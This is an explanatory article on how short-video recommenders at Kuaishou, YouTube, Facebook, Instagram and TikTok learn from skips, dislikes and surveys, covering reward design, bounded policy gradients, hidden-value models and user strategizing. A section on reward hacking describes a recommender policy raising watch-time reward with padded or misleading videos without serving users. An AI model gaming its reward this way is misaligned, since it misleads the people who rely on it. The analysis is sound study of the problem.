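Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of that sum is zero. If a quarter of plays earn +1 and the rest earn 0, the average update is the same as with rewards of +0.75 and −0.25. This holds only approximately for OneRec-V2, because part of its data comes from Kuaishou's older recommender and it treats negative rewards differently from positive ones. But in practice a short play still counts against a video, and a two-second play counts as much as a twelve-second one.

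Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for language models, explicitly subtracts the average reward of a group of candidates from each candidate's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five of every 32 candidates a reward of 1 and the other 27 a reward of 0, which GRPO converts to about 2.3 and −0.4. The OneRec team leaves out this adjustment, arguing that its definitions of positive and negative are already strict enough.

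Alongside reinforcement learning, OneRec-V2 keeps learning to predict videos that Kuaishou has recently shown. The OneRec team describes no filter that removes skipped videos from this training. If there is none, it also slightly raises the probability that the model assigns to videos that users left immediately.

### The trouble with negative rewards

Policy-gradient methods commonly maximise $A\,p/p_{\text{old}}$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of choosing an item and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability when the item was chosen. The gradient is

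$$\frac{A}{p_{\text{old}}}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Kuaishou's older recommender doesn't produce a comparable probability for the videos it picked, so for these the OneRec team sets $p_{\text{old}}$ equal to $p$. The factor in front becomes $A/p$, which grows as the item becomes less likely. At $p=0.001$, its size is 1,000.

A large factor makes sense for a reward of +1, because an unlikely item's probability has plenty of room to rise. When the reward is −1, the factor should instead be small, since the model already hardly ever chooses the item and its probability can't fall much further. The usual safeguard, clipping, ignores certain updates once $p/p_{\text{old}}$ moves too far from 1, but here that ratio is always 1, so clipping never takes effect.

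The team's alternative, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), changes the denominator. For negative rewards, it uses

$$\max(p_{\text{old}},\,1-p)$$

At $p=0.001$, the factor is 1/0.999, or about 1.001. The idea comes from the log loss used to train ordinary click models, where the penalty for a label of 0 is $-\ln(1-p)$ and its slope is $1/(1-p)$.

The factor of 1,000 makes the danger sound greater than it is. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on OneRec-V2, analysed the push on the raw output $z$ instead. Because $\partial p/\partial z=p(1-p)$, the $1/p$ cancels and the push can't exceed 1 when $p_{\text{old}}=p$. What remains is a push that doesn't fade as the item disappears:

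| Probability $p$ | Ordinary factor | Bounded factor | Ordinary push on $z$ | Bounded push on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The ordinary method keeps penalising an item even after its probability is close to zero. Each penalty also raises the other items' raw outputs in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable items gain most. Repeated penalties can therefore concentrate too much probability on a few items.

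The push can become very large when the model's probability for an item has risen since it chose that item. If $p_{\text{old}}$ was 0.001 and $p$ is now 0.05, the ordinary push is 0.05 × 0.95/0.001, or 47.5. Standard clipping doesn't prevent this when the reward is negative, but GBPO limits the push to 0.05.

Zheng and colleagues compared GBPO with five other methods on public datasets. They counted a run as collapsed if the share of test cases with the right item in the top ten fell more than two percentage points below its earlier best. On reviews of computer games from Steam, the other five methods collapsed in each of three runs, and GBPO never did. Their best accuracy before collapsing was about the same as GBPO's, and one method's was slightly higher, so GBPO's benefit was stability. In an analysis of one Amazon dataset, collapses coincided with spikes in the size of negative updates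 relative to positive ones.

These experiments used review histories and rewards from a trained model, and included no skips. The OneRec team shows that gradients were steadier under GBPO, but reports no A/B test that changed only the training method.

The risk of unstable training may be another reason to keep short plays out of the negative class, though the OneRec team doesn't say so. Pan and colleagues found that quick skips on Kuaishou vastly outnumber explicit rejections, so assigning −1 to every skip would have multiplied the number of negative updates.

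Other generative recommenders do learn directly from inaction. *RedMall* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that collects products shown near each target item but not clicked. It finds the most common first part of their codes and adds a loss of $-\ln(1-p)$ for generating that part. This loss has the same bounded slope as GBPO. Since the first part of a code covers a broad class of products, a few non-clicks can count against the whole class. In offline tests, adding the loss raised the share of users' latest purchases found in the top 50 from 18.6% to 19.5%, but the A/B tests covered only the complete system. *KuaiRecV2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 484 million Kuaishou interactions with labels for both short views and "hate". A model trained only on clicks put 4.8% of clicked videos in its top 50 and none of the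 hated ones. Because people rarely press "hate" buttons, the test may have included too few hated videos to show whether explicit negatives are necessary. With only 50 hated videos, for example, a rate of 4.8% would have produced just two or three hits.

### Fewer videos, watched for longer

The OneRec team ran two sets of A/B tests of the new reward, using a small version of the model and comparing it with OneRec-V1. The first set examined where the training videos should come from. One version learned only from videos picked by Kuaishou's older recommender, and the other also learned from OneRec's own picks. These are the changes on the main Kuaishou app:

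| Measure | Older recommender's picks only | With OneRec's own picks |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Video views | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Follows | +2.274% | +3.661% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |
| Forwards | −2.162% | +3.426% |

In the first version, people watched fewer videos but spent about 2% longer on each. The pattern was the same on Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version of the app, where views fell 2.2% and comments fell 4.9%. Length buckets should prevent the system from simply switching to longer videos, but some bias remains within each bucket. The OneRec-V2 paper doesn't give the average length of the videos people watched, so the extra time could come from better recommendations, longer videos or both.

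Adding OneRec's own picks to the training data removed the losses, probably because the model could then learn from its own mistakes. If it favours a video that the older recommender never shows, the older data has no record of people skipping it. With the model's own picks included, those skips give the video a reward of zero, and the model shifts towards videos that are rewarded.

The second set of tests compared this reward with a reward model, which OneRec-V1 had used. A reward model is a separate model that predicts several kinds of response and combines them into a score. All three versions below used the new architecture, and the figures again come from the main app.

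| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Forwards | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

The reward based on user feedback produced slightly more time in the app, while the reward model produced far more likes, comments and forwards. The OneRec team's explanation is that the feedback reward depends mainly on playing time, while the reward model combines several goals.

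Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The "user feedback" version in this set has the same setup as the version trained with OneRec's own picks in the first set, but comments rose by only 0.9%, compared with 6.4% in the first set. The OneRec team doesn't explain the gap or give margins of error.

### Does real feedback prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking is when a policy increases its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The OneRec team argues that rewards based on user feedback can avoid this, but elsewhere claims only that they reduce the risk.

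The argument is sound for reward models. A reward model scores videos that nobody has watched, and a policy can learn to produce the ones it overrates. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) describes this problem in another generative recommender, where a ranking model scored unfamiliar outputs unreliably. At the retailer JD.com, Xu, Yao and Zou found such scores unreliable enough that they applied reinforcement learning only to selected examples (*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, 2026). OneRec-V2 avoids this weakness because it rewards only plays that actually happened.

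But playing time is also a stand-in for what people want. A video can earn +1 by repeatedly postponing a promised reveal, or by playing on while the viewer is out of the room. The policy can benefit by choosing more of these videos, without exploiting errors in a reward model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GBPO makes training more stable but doesn't ensure that the reward reflects what users value.

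In the version trained only on the older recommender's picks, watch time rose, but comments per view fell by about 4% and forwards by about 1%. This isn't clear proof of reward hacking, because follows per view rose by about 3%, and people may comment less when they are absorbed. Still, training on real feedback alone didn't ensure that all the other signs of interest rose with the reward.

Time in the app can't settle the question either, because it is so close to what the reward measures. Retention is better evidence. In a week-long test of the full system, Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure rose by 0.069% on the main app and 0.034% on Kuaishou Lite, while time in the app rose by 0.467% and 0.741%. The OneRec team doesn't report a user survey or the change in dislikes, which are the only response its reward treats as negative.

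In the main test, OneRec-V2 handled only part of the test group's requests. In a separate test on 1% of traffic, it handled all requests. Likes, comments and forwards rose sharply, but views of "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite compared with OneRec-V1. The test changed both the architecture and the reward, so it can't show which caused the drop. The reward could well have contributed, because a video that nobody has been shown can't receive a reward of +1, and its probability falls whenever another video receives one.

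## YouTube Shorts: the skip as a noisy measurement

OneRec-V2 gives a skipped video a reward of zero. Two years earlier, Google had trained a recommender directly on skips, as examples of what not to show. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes this work, done on a short-form platform with billions of users. The platform is unnamed but is almost certainly YouTube. Two of the researchers also worked on a 2026 model for YouTube Shorts, the service's feed of vertical videos. That model treats a skip as one noisy measurement of something nobody can observe.

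### A loss for what not to recommend

The 2023 change was to retrieval, the stage that picks a few hundred candidates for a ranking model to sort. The retrieval model compares a user's history with each video and gives the video a probability $p$ of being recommended. These probabilities add up to one, as in OneRec-V2.

Ordinary training takes the videos that got a good response and minimises $-\ln p$ for each. Dislikes and skips might appear in the history, but no part of the training objective penalises recommending those videos. Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" loss, $-\ln(1-p)$, for every video with a negative response:

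$$-\sum_{i\in\text{positive}} r_i\ln p_i\;-\sum_{i\in\text{negative}} w_i\ln(1-p_i)$$

Engineers can use the weights $r_i$ and $w_i$ to account for how strong and how common each kind of feedback is. Giving the ordinary loss a negative weight would also lower $p$, but its gradient explodes as $p$ nears zero. The same problem later arose with negative rewards in OneRec-V2.

The new loss avoids this in the same way as OneRec-V2's bounded method. The less likely the model already was to recommend a video, the less a skip lowers that probability, so a skip has little effect on a video the model was unlikely to recommend.

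The paper counts dislikes and skips as negative events, but doesn't give the viewing time below which a view became a skip. In the user's history, each past video has a yes-or-no mark for a dislike, while a skip appears only as a short dwell time.

The researchers tested the two events separately. On the homepage, they compared three ways of using dislikes with a retrieval model that ignored them:

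| Use of dislikes | Change in dislike rate |
|---|---|
| Mark them in the history | −0.34% (not significant) |
| Remove disliked videos from the history | −0.84% |
| Mark them in the history and train on them | −2.44% |

With the last method, repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. The number of people who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%. The second result is better evidence that users were happier, because the new training didn't use dismissals.

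The skip test ran on the platform's full-screen feed. "Overall user enjoyment", which the paper doesn't define, rose by 0.40%, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. The second increase may mean that people enjoyed the feed more or that they found it harder to stop. Repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%, but diversity also rose by 0.88%, so people may have had fewer chances to skip the same creator twice.

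### How quickly the model responds

Live results can't isolate how much a single dislike changes the next recommendations. Wang and colleagues therefore ran 2,000 simulations in which an artificial user responded at random to 49 recommended videos. At the fiftieth video, each simulation split into two branches. The user watched for the same long time in both, then pressed "dislike" in only one. The researchers compared how many of the next recommendations in each branch came from the same creator or the same cluster of similar content.

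Marking the dislike in the history cut similar recommendations by about 23%. Adding training on dislikes brought the reduction to 60.8% for content and 64.1% for creators. If 10% of the next recommendations would otherwise have had similar content, marking alone would lower that share to 7.7%, and marking and training together would lower it to 3.9%. These figures come from a simulation of the retrieval model alone. On the live service, the ranking stage also responds to dislikes, which helps explain why the dislike rate changed much less than the simulated recommendations.

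The researchers didn't simulate skips, whose effect would have been harder to isolate. A user can dislike a video and still give it a long view, so the two branches differ only in the dislike. But a skip replaces the long view, so the comparison would mix the effect of the skip with the loss of a positive signal.

### Separating a skip from the circumstances

In the 2023 loss, a skip differs from a dislike only in its weight. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, September 2026) starts from the fact that a short view can mean low interest, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. Its model assumes that each impression has a hidden value for the viewer, and that watch time, completion, skips, likes, shares, dislikes and survey answers all measure this value with some error. The model must estimate this value before the video plays, so the reactions serve only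 as training targets.

The model predicts each reaction in two parts. A baseline uses only the video's length, the session context and the user's general habits, so it has no information about whether this video suits this person. A second path adds a correction based on the hidden value, $z$. For a yes-or-no reaction $k$,

$$\ell_k=b_k(x_b)+\delta_k(z),\qquad P(\text{reaction }k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_k}}$$

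where $x_b$ stands for the baseline's inputs, $b_k$ for the baseline's output and $\delta_k$ for the correction, or residual.

Suppose the full model gives two people the same 40% chance of skipping a Short. For videos of this length in sessions like these, the baseline predicts a 60% chance for one viewer, who is restless, and 20% for the other, who is patient. On the scale of $\ell$, the baselines are 0.41 and −1.39, and the full model's prediction is −0.41 for both. The residual is therefore −0.81 for the restless viewer, which means the video suits them unusually well, and +0.98 for the patient viewer, which means it suits them unusually badly.

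The baseline also affects how much the model learns from each skip. As with ordinary click labels, each training example pushes the model by the label minus the prediction. When the prediction is just the baseline, a skip by the restless viewer pushes the residual by 0.4 and a skip by the patient viewer pushes it by 0.8, twice as much.

Chang and colleagues train the baseline with its own loss and prevent the main training from altering it. Otherwise, training could divide the prediction between the two paths in any way that kept it accurate, and $z$ might absorb the effect of video length. This could still happen to some extent, because the part of the model that estimates $z$ receives every input, including length. To check for this, the researchers compared videos of different lengths. Predicted watch time rose with length, as it should, while the part of $z$ that represents consumption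 stayed roughly flat.

The method can also discount real preferences. If people skip long Shorts because most are padded, the baseline treats those skips as a normal effect of length. If someone skips twenty videos in a row because the feed is poor, the method may attribute the twentieth skip to the session context. Yahoo's adjustment for device and format had the same weakness.

### Consumption, active response and valence

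The hidden value consists of three numbers: consumption, active response and valence (whether a response is positive or negative). Suppose three people watch the same long video to the end, and then one scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike". Their consumption is the same, but the two who pressed a button differ from the first in active response and from each other in valence.

To keep these meanings stable, the designers limit which numbers can influence which predictions. Of the three, only consumption helps predict how people watch, while active response and valence together help predict explicit feedback. Without these limits, the numbers could swap or blend roles without making the predictions worse.

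The ranking score uses consumption and valence but leaves out active response, because a tendency to press buttons isn't evidence of preference. Skips presumably count as consumption signals, although the paper doesn't fully list which signals belong to which category. If so, a skip lowers the estimate of how much the person would watch but doesn't change valence, so it isn't treated as evidence that they would object to the video.

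Most views produce no survey answer or other explicit response. The training loss therefore multiplies each reaction's error by a mask, which is 1 if the reaction was validly observed and 0 if it is missing. Suppose YouTube gets one survey answer per 1,000 views, and 80% of the answers are favourable. A model that treated missing answers as unfavourable would estimate that viewers are satisfied with 0.08% of views. With the mask, it trains only on the answers and estimates 80%.

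Masking doesn't make the people who answer typical of those who don't. It also can't be applied to every blank, because the model still needs some views without a like to count as zeros. The paper doesn't explain how it distinguishes a missing response from a "no".

### What the model predicts well

Chang and colleagues score predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. For skips, the model ranks views from most to least likely to be skipped. Each real skip in the ranking has a precision, which is the share of views from the top of the list down to that skip that are real skips. PR-AUC is roughly the average of these precisions. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of all views that are skips.

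| Reaction | Baseline alone | Hidden value alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0.184 | 0.502 | 0.510 |
| Completion | 0.307 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Like | 0.186 | 0.072 | 0.319 |
| Dislike | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0054 |

For skips, the baseline adds very little to the hidden value. It matters more for likes, because some people press the button constantly and others never do, so the model has to account for both the person's habits and how well the video suits them.

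The hidden value can depend on any information the system has about a video, including qualities that affect everyone, so the 0.502 doesn't show that skips mostly reflect personal taste. For example, a Short with a dull opening could get a low value for nearly every viewer, and one with a misleading hook could get a high one.

YouTube's new model predicted likes and dislikes better than the previous one and reduced the error in predicted watch time by 4.6%, but its score for completion fell from 0.690 to 0.672. On average, its completion score was 0.0032 higher than the old model's for videos longer than 60 seconds and 0.0053 lower for shorter ones. The researchers argue that the old model's results were inflated because it relied on people's tendency to finish short videos more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new model's 0.672 includes the baseline, which also uses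 video length.

The researchers couldn't compare the two models on skips because the old and new systems defined a skip differently. The paper gives neither definition. The definition affects the score even when predictions are no better. If one rule labels 10% of views as skips and another labels 30%, random guessing scores about 0.10 under the first rule and 0.30 under the second. The 0.510 score is therefore useful for comparing parts of the new model, but it gives little evidence about whether YouTube became better at predicting skips.

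In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, and the measures YouTube monitors for side effects didn't change. New videos also did more than 2% better at attracting early engagement and reaching a wider audience, whereas OneRec-V2 had sharply reduced views of new videos on Kuaishou.

### Is the hidden value preference?

The meaning of a hidden value depends on which reactions it is used to explain and on what the designers assume about them. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) show how much can depend on one assumption. They estimated whether Twitter users valued their notifications. As an anchor, they assumed that nobody who pressed "See less often" had valued the notification. They then used a map of which actions lead to which others to work out what each action implied about value.

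The estimate started at a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. The table shows how each action changed that estimate under two versions of the map. One version left out the fact that people often open a notification before deciding to press "See less often".

| Action | Without that link | With that link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Stay more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Stay more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

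The data were the same, but lingering changed from evidence against value to strong evidence for it.

The YouTube model has no single anchor of this kind. Watch time determines which direction of consumption is high, while survey answers and negative actions help determine which end of valence is good. Consumption therefore measures how much a person is likely to watch beyond what the circumstances predict. A video that people dislike but can't look away from will have a high consumption score. Only valence can then count against it, and valence depends on the minority who press a button or answer a survey.

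Chang and colleagues trained the model from scratch three times to support their claim that the three numbers mean what their names suggest. Each time, liked videos and explicitly rejected ones were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence. This shows that the meaning is stable across runs, but the model also learned valence from likes and rejections.

Explicit feedback is also an imperfect reference point. YouTube decided to remove the dislike button from Shorts because a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025) reports that YouTube had already tried merging the button with "Not interested". PPC Land dates the removal announcement to 25 June 2026, about three months before the paper appeared. Viewers can still choose "Not interested", and YouTube now asks them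 why.

Tubefilter (2026) adds that female creators received a disproportionate number of dislikes. A model that learns valence partly from dislikes could therefore rank their videos lower. Milli and colleagues recommend checking whether a measure of value varies with the sex or race of an item's author, but the Shorts paper reports no such check.

The 2.67% rise in enjoyment doesn't settle the question, because YouTube hasn't disclosed the metric. The test was randomised, so it is good evidence that the new model caused the rise. But if YouTube calculates the metric from watch time and likes, the result shows only that a model trained on watch time and likes can produce more of them. Survey answers from both halves of the test would be much stronger evidence of enjoyment, and YouTube does use surveys to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". The metric could also be another model's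 prediction of satisfaction, like one Google used in its 2023 tests, and some of the rise might then come from errors in that model's predictions.

Milli and colleagues chose not to report engagement figures for their system because, they argued, engagement can't validate a measure designed to differ from it. They suggest comparing the measure with what users say they value, and checking whether more people complain or leave.

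### The swipe figure that creators see

YouTube's public list of its main recommendation signals includes likes, dislikes and surveys, but not skips. However, YouTube gives creators a figure for skips called "Viewed (vs. Swiped away)", which its analytics pages define as the percentage of times viewers watched a Short instead of swiping past it. According to Shortimize, which sells analytics for short videos, the figure is now called "Stayed to watch" and counts people who stay past the "initial seconds".

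Ritchie (2023), writing as YouTube's liaison to creators in *Rene's Top Five on YouTube*, explained that a Short had to play for a certain number of seconds to count as a view, but that the number "can and does change". YouTube doesn't publish it. Search Engine Journal reports that Todd Sherman, then head of Shorts, told creators that a view should reflect a decision to watch.

Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a Short as viewed as soon as it starts to play, and YouTube (2026) extended this rule to all its formats in August. YouTube now calls the older, stricter count "engaged views". If the feed plays a Short 1,000 times and 300 people swipe away at once, the Short gets 1,000 views and 700 engaged views, with 70% of viewers staying to watch. YouTube said its recommendations did not change. It hasn't said whether leaving within the "initial seconds" matches either definition of a skip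 in its ranking models.

Average view duration is still based on engaged views, so it leaves out most people who swipe away. Suppose 90% of viewers stay for one Short and watch it for an average of 12 seconds, while 50% stay for another and watch it for 22 seconds. Ignoring the moments before a swipe, both Shorts average about 11 seconds of viewing per impression. A creator who follows the swipe figure will want to make more videos like the first, and one who follows average duration, more like the second.

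Creators get plenty of advice on how to respond to the swipe figure, but there is little direct evidence of how they actually respond. When YouTube stopped updating dislike counts for Shorts, it told creators to monitor likes and the ratio of views to swipes, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Shorts Dislike Data Stops Updating by Month's End*. YouTube also advises them to hook viewers in the first seconds and to deliver what the title and thumbnail promise. A CoSchedule marketing guide calls the figure a measure of "hook health" and recommends changing the first second, the pacing or the framing if too many people swipe.

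Shortimize cites an April 2023 study by Paddy Galloway of 5,400 Shorts from 33 channels. In the most successful Shorts, 70% to 90% of viewers usually stayed, and Shorts below 60% rarely did well. This correlation doesn't show that a stronger opening would have brought a weak Short more viewers, because a good video may both hold people at the start and get more recommendations for other reasons. But creators who treat the 70% to 90% range as a target have a reason to work on their openings first.

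Creators have less information about whether viewers were glad they stayed. YouTube Studio, where creators see their figures, shows no survey score, according to OutlierKit, another analytics vendor. If a misleading hook keeps more people watching but annoys them, the creator sees the swipe figure improve and, since the end of June, no longer sees new dislikes.

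## What users mean by a skip: surveys, a laboratory experiment and test accounts

Asking viewers is the most direct way to find out whether they were glad they stayed or skipped. Kuaishou checked its three-second rule with a pop-up questionnaire, and YouTube trains its hidden-value model partly on survey answers. Facebook and TikTok have built models that predict viewers' answers. Researchers outside the platforms have instead watched how people behave when they believe a recommender is learning from them, or have run test accounts and recorded how the feed responded.

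### Facebook Reels: "match your interests"

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the person about a video they have just viewed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to yes or no for training.

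Meta tested two ways of predicting the survey answers. One was its existing rule of thumb, which relied on people's past engagement with "interest clusters", or groups of related content, according to an abstract by Lv, Hogg and colleagues in RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* (2025). The other was a model trained on the answers.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
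| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the rated videos matched the viewer's interests. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. Of 1,000 rated videos, the old rule would have labeled about 370 as matches, more than half of them wrongly, and missed 215 of the 393 real matches.

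This shows how badly a system can do by assuming that someone who engages with a subject wants any video about it. It isn't a test of skips, because neither Meta nor Lv and colleagues describe the old rule as using a watch-time limit. Pan and colleagues found something similar on Kuaishou, where the videos people skipped often shared a category with ones they watched. Meta found that whether a video matches someone's interests also depends on the audio, production style, mood and the viewer's motivation.

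The survey model takes the main ranking model's predictions of people's behaviour as inputs. A platform can therefore learn a good deal about people's interest from their behaviour once it uses survey answers to interpret that behaviour, although more than a third of the model's predicted matches were still wrong.

Facebook now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In A/B tests on more than ten million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in engagement is more surprising because the model was built to improve the ratings. It suggests that people's survey answers usually agree with their behavior.

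Meta doesn't report how people rated the videos they had skipped. A platform could use those ratings to choose its label for a skip. If viewers said that 200 of 1,000 skipped videos matched their interests, a label of 0.2 would describe a skip better than 0. The platform would have to interpret the answers cautiously, since someone who left after one second can judge little more than the subject and the opening shot.

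The closest published comparison comes from Instagram, which Meta also owns. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that matches videos to interests people have declared. Among viewers with at least one declared interest, the matched recommendations compared with the others as follows:

| | Matched to a declared interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
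| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | – |

People also spent less time on the matched videos. A ranking formula based on three-second skips would have favoured the other recommendations, even though viewers liked the matched videos more often and used the controls more favourably on them. Perhaps people are choosier about subjects they know well, and either enjoy a matched video a lot or skip it immediately. However, Instagram didn't assign the two kinds of video at random, and they may have differed in length or style.

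### Correcting for who answers

Most people ignore most surveys, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Yu, Wen and colleagues at TikTok tried to correct for this in *USM* (2024), which describes two surveys that appear in the feed. The first asks whether the viewer liked a recent video, disliked it or felt neither way. The second asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why.

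A separate model estimates how likely each person is to answer a survey they are shown. Training then gives each answer the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{survey shown})}$$

Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 1,000 keen users, of whom 20% answer, and to 1,000 reluctant users, of whom 2% answer. If 10% of the keen users' answers and 40% of the reluctant users' answers are dislikes, TikTok receives 28 dislikes among 220 answers, or 13%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate counts each keen user's answer 5 times and each reluctant user's answer 50 times. The weighted total is 100 + 400 = 500 dislikes out of 2,000, or 25%.

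Eight people account for four-fifths of the dislikes in that estimate, so a few careless taps could change it a lot. The correction also assumes that the reluctant users who answered are typical of those who didn't. If some people reply only when a video has annoyed them, and the model can't predict this, giving their answers a weight of 50 overstates how common dislikes are.

The weights made the satisfaction model better at identifying disliked videos. Among the quarter of people least likely to answer the survey, it identified the disliked video in a pair 85.5% of the time, up from 71%. When TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These are useful checks because the model wasn't trained on reports or dislikes. Yu and colleagues don't compare the survey answers with skips, but they plan to add skips to a later model.

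Many users don't respond to feedback buttons, just as many don't respond to surveys. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined data from 27,000 Kuaishou users, who had watched an average of more than a thousand videos each. About 29% had pressed a button to reject or report a video at least once. Kuaishou could learn what the other 71% disliked only from what they did while watching.

### Skipping on purpose

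People sometimes give implicit feedback on purpose. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) used interviews to identify nine kinds that people gave to shape their recommendations and 13 that they gave without that purpose.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, set out the difference in a simple model. Let $U(Z_t,B_t)$ be the benefit a user gets from responding to item $Z_t$ with behaviour $B_t$. A naive user chooses whatever gives the most benefit now. A strategic user chooses a way of behaving that maximises the expected total over all $T$ items:

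$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

The two can respond differently to the same video. Suppose a user would enjoy a cat video (worth 2) but believes that watching it will fill the next ten places with cat videos (worth 1 each), while skipping it will bring a mixture (worth 1.5 each). Watching gives a total of 12 and skipping gives 15, so the strategic user skips a video they would have enjoyed.

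To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed the results for 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay them.

The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information. In reality, the player selected every song at random from the same collection.

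People who expected recommendations behaved quite differently from the others:

| Behaviour in the second session | Difference |
|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +3.6 |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | +6.9 |

They also listened to each song for about a fifth less time. Both groups heard a random selection of songs, so the extra skips came from what people believed would happen later rather than from differences in the songs.

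What people were told about the algorithm mainly affected how often they used the buttons. Those told that likes counted pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time counted. Neither message significantly changed the number of quick skips. Listening times varied more among people who thought listening time mattered, as one would expect if people were exaggerating their preferences, but the difference could have been due to chance.

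Cen and colleagues suggest that participants went through songs quickly so that they could give more feedback. If so, they made many of the extra skips to hear the next song, and a system that counted those skips as dislikes would be wrong about the songs. The experiment doesn't show that people skip more because they think skips are the signal. The increase in quick skips was larger among people under 35, who made 5.6 more when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.3 more among older people.

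Participants also described what they do on ordinary platforms. One clicks away quickly because otherwise "the algorithm may think I am interested". Another has listened to a mediocre song by a favourite artist so that the platform would keep recommending that artist's music. Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of participants clearly described strategic behaviour, but they used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its results varied widely over ten attempts.

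A deliberate skip can be as good a signal as a spontaneous one. If a user skips a song to get fewer songs like it, a system that shows fewer is doing as they asked, even though the skip doesn't show that they disliked the song. But the system can't distinguish deliberate skips from spontaneous ones, and the proportion of each can change. If a platform announced that it had started learning from skips, people might skip more the next day with no change in their tastes. A model trained on the previous month's data would interpret the extra skips as a loss of interest. For the same reason, an A/B test can mislead if one version makes people more aware that the system is learning from them.

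The participants had signed up for a study and used an unfamiliar player for ten minutes. The effects could be weaker on a real service, where few people think about the algorithm at every song. They could also be stronger, because participants who already behave strategically on Spotify may have done so in both groups, hiding part of the difference.

### What TikTok does with a skip

Whether strategic skipping works depends on how the platform responds. Outsiders can test this with an audit, in which researchers program accounts to behave in fixed ways and record what appears in each account's feed.

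In early audits of TikTok, viewing time had an important but not dominant influence on the feed. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that following a creator changed the feed most, and that watching a video for longer had about as much influence as liking it. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, combined programmed accounts with viewing histories donated by real users. They found a similar ranking of signals and estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos reflected the user's interests.

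Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated this work in January and February 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that watching was the strongest signal. They ran pairs of accounts through four sessions of 250 videos. One account in each pair either watched videos with certain hashtags for longer than the rest, liked videos, or followed creators. Playing a video for less than its full length had little effect, but playing it four times had a strong effect.

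TikTok may have changed its system, but watching may also have ranked first among the signals partly because TikTok wasn't counting the test accounts' likes and follows. The researchers used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of these accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The results also changed with the method of comparing hashtags, so the ranking of signals is less certain than the finding that viewing time alone can steer a feed.

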